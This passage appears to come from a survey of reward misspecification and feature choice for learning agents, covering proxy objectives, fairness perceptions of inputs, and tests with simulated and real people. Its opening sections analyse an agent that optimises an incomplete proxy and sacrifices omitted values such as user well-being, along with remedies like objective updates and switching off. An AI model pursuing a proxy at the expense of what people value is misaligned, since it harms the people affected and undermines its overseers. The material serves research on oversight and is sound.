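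Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows one possible path from an invented starting point, on which the system takes equally from the two omitted attributes:

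| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and the true utility rise together, so the designers would have good reason to think the system was working. By the third row, the true utility has lost all of its improvement. The last 1% of improvement in the proxy then reduces the remaining true utility by more than a tenth.

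Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can exceed any limit under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable. This tends to happen when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, or uses more resources. If attributes always traded one for one at equal value, moving resources between them would never change the total, and harm would no longer be guaranteed. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to cause such a loss.

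In the recommendation example, too much optimisation causes limited harm. Resource use grows with the square of well-being, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The system therefore stops lowering well-being at zero, and utility never falls below 14.1 on this path.

Teaching risk bounds the loss when a learner imitates a teacher but misses some features. An agent that optimises a proxy has no demonstration to keep it near acceptable behaviour. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment (2018)* argues that designers should expect proxies to leave things out and not blame this only on poor engineering, since people who write contracts can't cover every outcome either.

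### Updating the objective as the agent acts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This isn't enough by itself, because the robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first inspection. The only safe choice would be to switch the robot off immediately.

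Updating becomes useful if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as the proxy's improvement requires. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Sensitivity is the utility gained from slightly more of an attribute, per unit of resource used. In the recommendation example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), where sᵢ is the attribute's level. At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being have about 0.07, so the designers should improve revenue and engagement quality first. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the designers should stop, with a utility of 20 instead of 14.1.

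The proof guarantees improvement only near the current state, so the person has to check more often if the robot moves faster. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. It also requires utility to be concave and the resource constraint to be convex, which means roughly that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility, and uses no fewer resources, than the one before.

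Another solution is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. Combining this restriction with regular updates to the proxy leads to the best possible state, if each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes. But the robot would have to protect things that aren't in its objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult.

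Their case for interaction also assumes a supervisor who sees the full state, knows how much each attribute matters and makes no mistakes. Real designers leave well-being out of the objective partly because they can't measure it well, so they would also have trouble noticing its decline. Some sensors may therefore be more useful to the people supervising an agent than to the agent. Occasional surveys could show supervisors that the tutoring program was wearing students out, even if the program never received the answers.

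### Which inputs people consider fair

People also object to inputs for reasons unrelated to results. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps judges decide whether to release defendants on bail. Respondents rated the use of ten kinds of information from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair), with 4 as neutral. The table shows the answers of 196 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform:

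| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
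| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

More than half of these respondents considered five of the ten inputs unfair, although none directly records race or sex. The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm chose to resemble the US population, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed less with each other.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties that might explain the ratings. They asked whether the information is reliable, relevant, private or under the person's control, whether it causes the outcome, and whether using it creates a vicious cycle. To cover discrimination, they also asked whether using the information harms protected groups and whether belonging to such a group causes the information. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their answers, more than any other reason.

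A single statistical model used people's ratings of these properties to predict whether they would call an input fair. It was right about 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk sample, compared with 57% for always guessing "fair". People therefore seem to reason in similar ways from the properties to a verdict. They disagreed much more about the properties themselves, especially about what causes what.

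This suggests that better evidence could settle some arguments about features. If students object to the webcam because they think it can't recognise frustration, a test of its accuracy is relevant to their objection. But the influence could also run the other way, since people who already dislike an input may be quicker to call it irrelevant. Asking about fairness in the same survey hardly changed how people rated the properties, which is some evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

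Later research has found similar patterns. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making (2021)*, a review covering six studies of input features, reports that people considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness (2020)* describes earlier evidence that very liberal respondents were more critical of the inputs to bail decisions than very conservative ones. A designer who consults only like-minded people could easily get an unrepresentative answer.

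*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 234 US participants about tools that predict reoffending. Of these participants, 91.5% accepted criminal history as an input, 35.5% accepted age, 17.5% accepted sex and 6.0% accepted race. All the participants had a university degree, so the figures may not represent the wider public.

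In the main part of that study, participants judged whether it was fair for two similar defendants to receive different risk ratings. Showing them the defendants' age, sex or race made no statistically significant difference to their answers. Nguyen and colleagues also considered the participants' written reasons and legal arguments, and concluded that a check for equal treatment should take account of age and sex but ignore race. Most participants, however, didn't want a tool to use age or sex when predicting risk.

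An input can therefore be unacceptable for making decisions but useful for checking them. In the tutoring example, the designer needs to know each student's group to discover that the detector fails for a fifth of them, even if the program never receives that information. EU law makes a similar distinction. The July 2026 amendment lets more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

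These surveys show that people distinguish between inputs for reasons that a measure of performance leaves out. But they concern predictions about defendants, not agents that learn by trial and error, and none covered students' views on webcams, so they don't show which inputs students would accept.

### Who should choose

Designers have a good claim to choose the features because they know what each sensor costs, how it fails and what the law allows, and because they can be held accountable for the result. But they gain from better performance and experience little of the intrusion. Their expertise also doesn't guarantee that others will accept their choices, as the ratings of COMPAS's inputs show.

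Users know what they find intrusive, and the choice of features affects them. *Algorithmic Fairness (2025)* describes three ways to ask for their judgement, based on work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. People who don't yet know a feature's effects can say whether it is fair, or people can say whether it is fair if it makes predictions more accurate, or even if it increases disparities between groups. The last two questions matter for the webcam because a student might accept it for a large improvement in teaching but not for a small one.

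Votes on which features to use can reflect prejudice, and a majority can approve a feature that harms a minority. Opinions may also change as people learn more. Approval rates for individual features don't determine how many people approve of the whole set. If 60% of users approve each of three features, the share who approve all three could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Students may also feel unable to refuse, which is partly why the EU banned emotion recognition in schools instead of leaving it to consent.

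Automatic selection can test more combinations than any person and find effects that nobody would guess, such as the harm from the hopper's horizontal position. It also applies the same standard to every candidate. However, it ignores any drawback that its objective leaves out, so it would recommend the bedroom camera over the button for even the smallest measurable advantage.

People and automatic methods can both contribute to the decision. The law and the affected users can first rule out inputs that no gain would justify. An automatic method can then estimate what the remaining candidates are worth, and the designer can compare those estimates with the costs. VDR would be useful because it estimates the gain from a distinction before anyone installs a sensor, so users could judge a specific proposal without first giving up their data. They would need to know that the estimate assumes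 a perfect sensor, and they should be able to change their minds after living with the real one.

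## Tests with simulated and real people

A change in what an agent observes can involve people in four roles. Most published tests cover only one role, often with a fixed rule in place of the person:

| Role | What the person does | Method tested | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Adds a feature or sensor | VDR | A fixed rule |
| Teacher | Demonstrates a feature | FERL | 12 people |
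| Operator | Corrects a feature's value while the agent runs | DRS | A fixed rule |
| User | Behaves in ways the agent observes, like a student | None of the three | Nobody |

LIMEN's searches need none of these people once they start, because training results supply the feedback.

### VDR's simulated designer

Keramati and Brunskill tested VDR, which looks for observations worth splitting, on two standard simulated tasks. Their simulated designer accepts the best proposal if its score reaches 0.25. It then looks up the true states behind the observation and assigns each one to the half VDR chose for most visits to that state. Suppose an observation covers states A and B, and VDR put 70% of the visits to A and 20% of the visits to B in the first half. The designer assigns A to the first half and B to the second, so the agent can always tell them apart from then on.

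The first task, Cheese Maze, is a small maze in which several cells produce the same observation. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, -1 for moving to an empty cell and -10 for hitting a wall. Reaching the cheese sends it back to the start. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and after every five episodes VDR checked whether to make a split.

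VDR found the optimal policy by splitting one observation shared by cells in the centre and on the left of the maze, which need different actions. It took fewer episodes than MC-AIXI-CTW, which had beaten U-Tree and other methods in earlier tests. But MC-AIXI-CTW had to distinguish those cells using the history of earlier steps, while VDR's designer supplied a new input that identified them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of VDR's advantage came from its algorithm rather than the extra information.

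In the second task, Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a goal on the right-hand hill. Keramati and Brunskill divided position and velocity into an 8×8 grid and treated its 64 cells as the true states. The agent began with only two observations. Each episode lasted at most 500 steps, and VDR considered a split every 20 episodes.

VDR learned the optimal policy in about 100 episodes after three splits, which gave it five observations in place of 64 states. The car always started at position −0.5 with a velocity of 0.03, and a second experiment with a starting velocity of 0.05 gave the same result. Keramati and Brunskill compared VDR with three methods that received position and velocity from the start:

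- Q-learning on a 20×20 grid.
- Tile coding, which describes the state with overlapping grids, here two of them.
- DQN, which estimates action values with a neural network, here with two hidden layers of 64 units.

They report a significant improvement over these baselines. Extra information can't explain it this time, but having fewer values to estimate might. With the task's usual three actions, Q-learning has to estimate 1,200 action values, while five observations require only 15. The fixed start also suits VDR because, in the standard version of the task, the same actions from the same start always produce the same result, so VDR's trajectory tree can replay a recorded episode exactly. A tutoring program wouldn't have this advantage, since it would teach a different student each time.

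Neither experiment included a designer who split observations at random or chose features without VDR's help. The results show that VDR can learn well with a cooperative designer, but not that its proposals are better than guesses.

### What a real designer lacks

The simulated designer knows the true state at every step. In the tutoring example, it could look up whether each student was frustrated, whereas a real designer would have only VDR's unnamed labels.

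The simulated designer has access to the true states, so it can also reduce the errors in VDR's labels by taking a majority vote over visits to the same state. If each label is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, the majority label over 100 visits is right about 97% of the time. A real designer can't take this vote without knowing which visits were to the same state.

The simulated designer also has a perfect sensor for any split that VDR requests, at no cost and with no delay. A real sensor makes mistakes that reduce the gain, and a sensor may not exist for some requests.

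False alarms also matter much less in the simulation than they would with a real designer. If VDR's labels reflect only chance, the simulated designer still divides the true states in some arbitrary way, which spreads the agent's data more thinly but does little other harm. A real designer could spend weeks looking for a sensor to detect a difference that doesn't exist.

A real designer would also have to choose the threshold. In VDR's main pseudocode, multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every score by ten, so a threshold of 0.25 has no fixed meaning across tasks.

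The tests were still worth running, because if VDR had failed with such a helpful designer, that would have been strong evidence against it. Keramati and Brunskill call the tests a proof of concept and leave a study with people to later work.

### FERL's study of new teachers

Bobu and colleagues tested whether people new to FERL could teach a robot a feature by guiding its arm along feature traces. They recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus, 11 of them men and all with technical backgrounds. The COVID-19 pandemic ruled out sessions with the real arm, so participants dragged a simulated one with a cursor.

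After watching a video and reading a manual, each participant practised by teaching the robot to keep 30 cm away from a person. They then saw a picture of their traces and the feature the robot had learned. In the main test, they gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with more space in front than at the side. They saw no results until they had taught all three.

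The practice may have made the test easier. The laptop feature was also a 30 cm horizontal distance, but around a different object, and the third feature was a more detailed version of the practice feature. The study provides less evidence about features unlike any the teacher has practised.

Bobu and colleagues compared the error of each feature from the participants with errors from two other groups. For the expert group, they recorded 20 traces per feature themselves in the simulator and drew 12 sets of ten, chosen to give errors similar to those on the real robot. For the random group, they used 12 untrained networks per feature.

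The participants' features had significantly lower errors than random features from an untrained network (p < 0.0001), and were much closer to the experts' features than to the random ones. An untrained network is easy to beat, so this result shows that people taught the robot something useful, but not that they taught it well enough for a particular job.

The difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.0964). If both groups taught equally well, a difference at least this large would still appear in nearly 10% of such studies. However, this result doesn't show that the groups were equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants' average error was 0.10 higher than the experts', give or take 0.12. The true difference could then be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.22, so the data would be consistent with no difference or with one twice as large as the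 0.10 observed.

To show that participants were as good as experts for practical purposes, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole range of plausible differences fell within that limit. The published result is closer to significance than it looks, because the test corrected for comparisons among all three groups. An uncorrected comparison of participants with experts on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.04. Bobu and colleagues themselves say the result doesn't mean the participants' features are as good as the experts'.

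The participants' features were still good enough to help the robot learn a reward. Bobu and colleagues combined each one with features the robot already knew and used an expert's corrections to set the weights. The resulting rewards had significantly lower errors than those the robot learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). The 2022 follow-up found that this advantage disappeared when novices had taught all the features.

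Participants also answered survey questions on a seven-point scale. They generally agreed that they could think of traces to give, understood how the traces affected the feature, and had taught successfully. The evidence that they found the process intuitive was weaker. Several blamed the cursor interface, and one wrote that moving the arm by hand would have been much easier. Bobu and colleagues warn that study participants may be inclined to answer positively.

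People who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). A robot might therefore use a teacher's confidence to decide whether to ask for more traces. The better teachers also gave higher ratings for their own success and for how easy the teaching was (both p ≈ 0.02), but these two findings are less certain because the researchers tested every survey question.

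The study's main limitation is that Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like, so the study tested only whether people could demonstrate a known feature. In ordinary use, someone who pushes the robot away from a laptop then has to work out which feature the robot is missing.

### Simulated corrections to concepts

An operator can help an agent after training by correcting its predictions about the current situation. If a program wrongly predicts that a door is closed, the operator changes that concept to "open" and the policy chooses an action again. Raman and colleagues simulated such corrections to test whether they are more effective with the concepts DRS selects.

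Their simulated operator picked half of an agent's concepts at random and corrected them perfectly. To leave room for improvement, they weakened the agents in every task except CartPole by training the concept-prediction networks for one pass through the data instead of 25 and by shortening the training of the policies.

After the corrections, agents using DRS's concepts earned 87% more reward than those using the best alternative in MiniGrid, 40% more in CartPole, 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. These figures compare ways of choosing concepts and don't measure how much the corrections helped. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS agents' reward by 7%, and correcting three-quarters raised it by 30%.

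DRS's lead in CartPole was at least 58% without corrections, 40% with half of the concepts corrected and 73% with three-quarters corrected. If these figures come from comparable agents, as the paper's descriptions suggest, correcting half of the concepts helped the best alternative proportionally more than it helped DRS. That difference could be chance, since each method had only six runs, but the figures aren't clear evidence that DRS makes every correction more valuable.

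Raman and colleagues also prove that a set of concepts with a lower abstraction error earns at least as much reward at any level of correction. The proof relies on two assumptions that can fail:

- A lower abstraction error means a higher reward when every concept is correct. In the earlier tutoring example with a morning bonus of 12, the clock has a lower abstraction error than frustration but earns less.
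- If one set of concepts does better than another at some level of accuracy, it also does better at every lower level. In Pong, DRS did poorly with true concept values but was among the best methods with predicted ones.

Real operators would probably behave very differently from the simulated one. The Pong agents used 57 concepts, so correcting half of them means checking about 28 at every decision, which nobody could do during a game. An operator would more likely correct a few obvious mistakes, which could be more or less useful than correcting a random half. Operators also make mistakes, and one who is right 90% of the time will make the agent worse by replacing the answers of a predictor that is right 95% of the time.

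### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Researchers have studied imperfect simulated people in more detail in preference-based reinforcement learning, where a teacher watches two short clips of an agent and chooses the better one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with six simulated teachers. Each teacher judges clips by a true reward function that the learning agent can't access:

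| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, but favours the clip with more reward |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of Oracle's answers |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

All six are versions of one program. Unless it skips the question or calls the clips equal, the program applies the noisily rational choice model, which FERL also uses, to the two clips:

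P(A ≻ B) = exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B)))

where G = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t. Here r_t is the reward at step t of a clip with H steps. A γ below 1 makes earlier steps count less. The program can then reverse the answer with a fixed probability.

Suppose clip A earns 10 on the first of its ten steps and clip B earns 5 on its last step. Oracle prefers A, but Myopic, which uses γ = 0.9, discounts A's reward to 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, and prefers B.

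Unlike Mistake, Stoc gives more wrong answers when the two clips are close. With β = 1, Stoc is wrong about 48% of the time when the clips differ by 0.1 and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. Mistake is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that the errors of a teacher like Mistake include labels that no reward function can explain. A learning method that handles errors on close comparisons well may therefore still fail with a teacher who sometimes presses the wrong button.

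Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On a difficult walking task with a four-legged robot, they did better with Skip and Equal than with Oracle. An interface that lets a person answer "neither" or "about the same" might therefore work better than one that forces a choice.

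*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses these models, adapting the five imperfect teachers to a setting in which each person labels single clips as good or bad. But Lee and colleagues caution that perhaps none of the teachers exactly matches how real people behave. All six teachers judge by a known reward function, so they can be used to test how an algorithm handles errors, but not how it handles a person who cares about something the researchers left out.

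### How simulated feedback differs from people's

Simulated feedback is popular because it is fast and repeatable. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, presents software that generates six types of feedback for large experiments. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than their own authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts.

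When researchers do compare simulated teachers with real people, agents often perform about equally well with either. In a study with 16 people, Muslimani and Taylor found consistent performance with human and simulated teachers on a task similar to CartPole. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people across seven datasets. The whole drop comes from two datasets for a walking robot, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Across the other five, the average was slightly higher with people, at 75.6 against 75.2.

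Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to give 100 ratings each in one or both of two robot tasks, using as many rating levels as they liked. Participants used between 4 and 12 levels, and some used a level only once. They also often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar rewards. The simulated teacher did this only when the clips fell on opposite sides of a cut-off. Agents trained on the human and simulated ratings still performed almost equally well.

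That similarity has limited meaning because these studies scored the agents with the simulator's own reward. The simulated teachers used the same reward to give feedback, so they were right by definition. When people wanted something else, such as a smoother movement, it counted as an error or had no effect on the score. The studies show that people can often teach a robot a goal the researchers already know, but not whether the robot learned what the people wanted, which matters more when a feature is missing.

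People's answers also depend on how researchers prepare them, an effect that a simulated teacher with fixed settings can't show. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants compared 50 pairs of clips after different kinds of training. Training them to judge clips by regret (how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible) led to near-optimal agents more often than the control training did. Training them to add up the rewards within each clip led to comparatively poor results.

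*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, for training language models, synthetic preference data from other language models performs comparably to human data in academic work, although leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. But research from 2026 found large differences between real users of a conversational system and language models playing those users.

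*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. They made the agents look more successful than they were with people. A tutoring program that needs to detect frustration might never encounter it in tests with simulated students like these.

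Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often agents succeed with people, so subtracting a fixed amount from the results wouldn't correct them. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated users. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, the rate with people was only 39.0%.

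Language models are also unreliable substitutes for the people an agent observes. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested a known effect in which people disclose more personal information when they have explicit control over it. Some simulated groups showed the opposite. The paper recommends using simulations to suggest possible concerns, but not to estimate how many people share them. For example, a school could use a language model to list reasons students might object to a webcam, but it would need to survey the students to learn how many object.

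### An experiment with real designers

To find out whether VDR helps the people it is meant for, researchers could give real designers its proposals and compare the results with designers' own choices and with random splits. One practical version would use simulated students, so that the researchers know the true states, but real designers, who don't:

1. Build three simulated tutoring programs. In each, a different hidden condition, such as frustration, tiredness or guessing, affects which action is best.
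2. Give designers a catalogue of sensors with realistic prices and error rates. Include some useless sensors, and add a second hidden condition to each program that nothing in the catalogue can detect.
3. Recruit 42 people who design such systems. Each works on all three programs, once with VDR's proposals, once with random splits and once with no proposals.
4. Give everyone the same kind of records, the same budget and the same time limit for each program, and let them buy nothing if they prefer.
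5. Continue training each agent with the chosen sensors for a fixed number of simulated students. Repeat this about 20 times to average out luck, then measure the return on new students.

The random splits should divide the true states at random and look exactly like VDR's proposals, and designers shouldn't know which kind they are receiving. If VDR's proposals beat designers' own choices but not random splits, the benefit probably comes from prompting people to look at the records again. If VDR's proposals beat both, the proposals themselves are useful.

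All the designers should work on the programs in the same order, but the order of the three forms of help should vary. With 42 designers, seven would follow each of the six possible orders, so each form of help would be used equally often with each program. The study would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, after allowing for two main comparisons. With 12 people, as in the FERL study, the difference would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

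Researchers should report return, sensor cost and designers' time separately. Suppose designers raise the average reward by 1.6 points per decision with or without VDR, but with VDR they spend $20 on sensors and 15 minutes of their time, instead of $45 and an hour. Comparing only returns would miss these savings. Researchers should measure time rather than just count proposals, because some proposals take longer to understand than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also accounts for time when it compares two kinds of feedback, multiplying the number of questions by the measured time per question.

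The study should also record how often designers correctly identify the hidden condition and how often they buy a sensor that can't help. Separately, real students could mark the sensors in the catalogue that they would refuse.

Finally, the researchers should run Keramati and Brunskill's simulated designer on the same three programs. Comparing its results with those of real designers who use VDR's proposals would show how much VDR's published performance depends on a designer who knows the true states and can install a perfect sensor.
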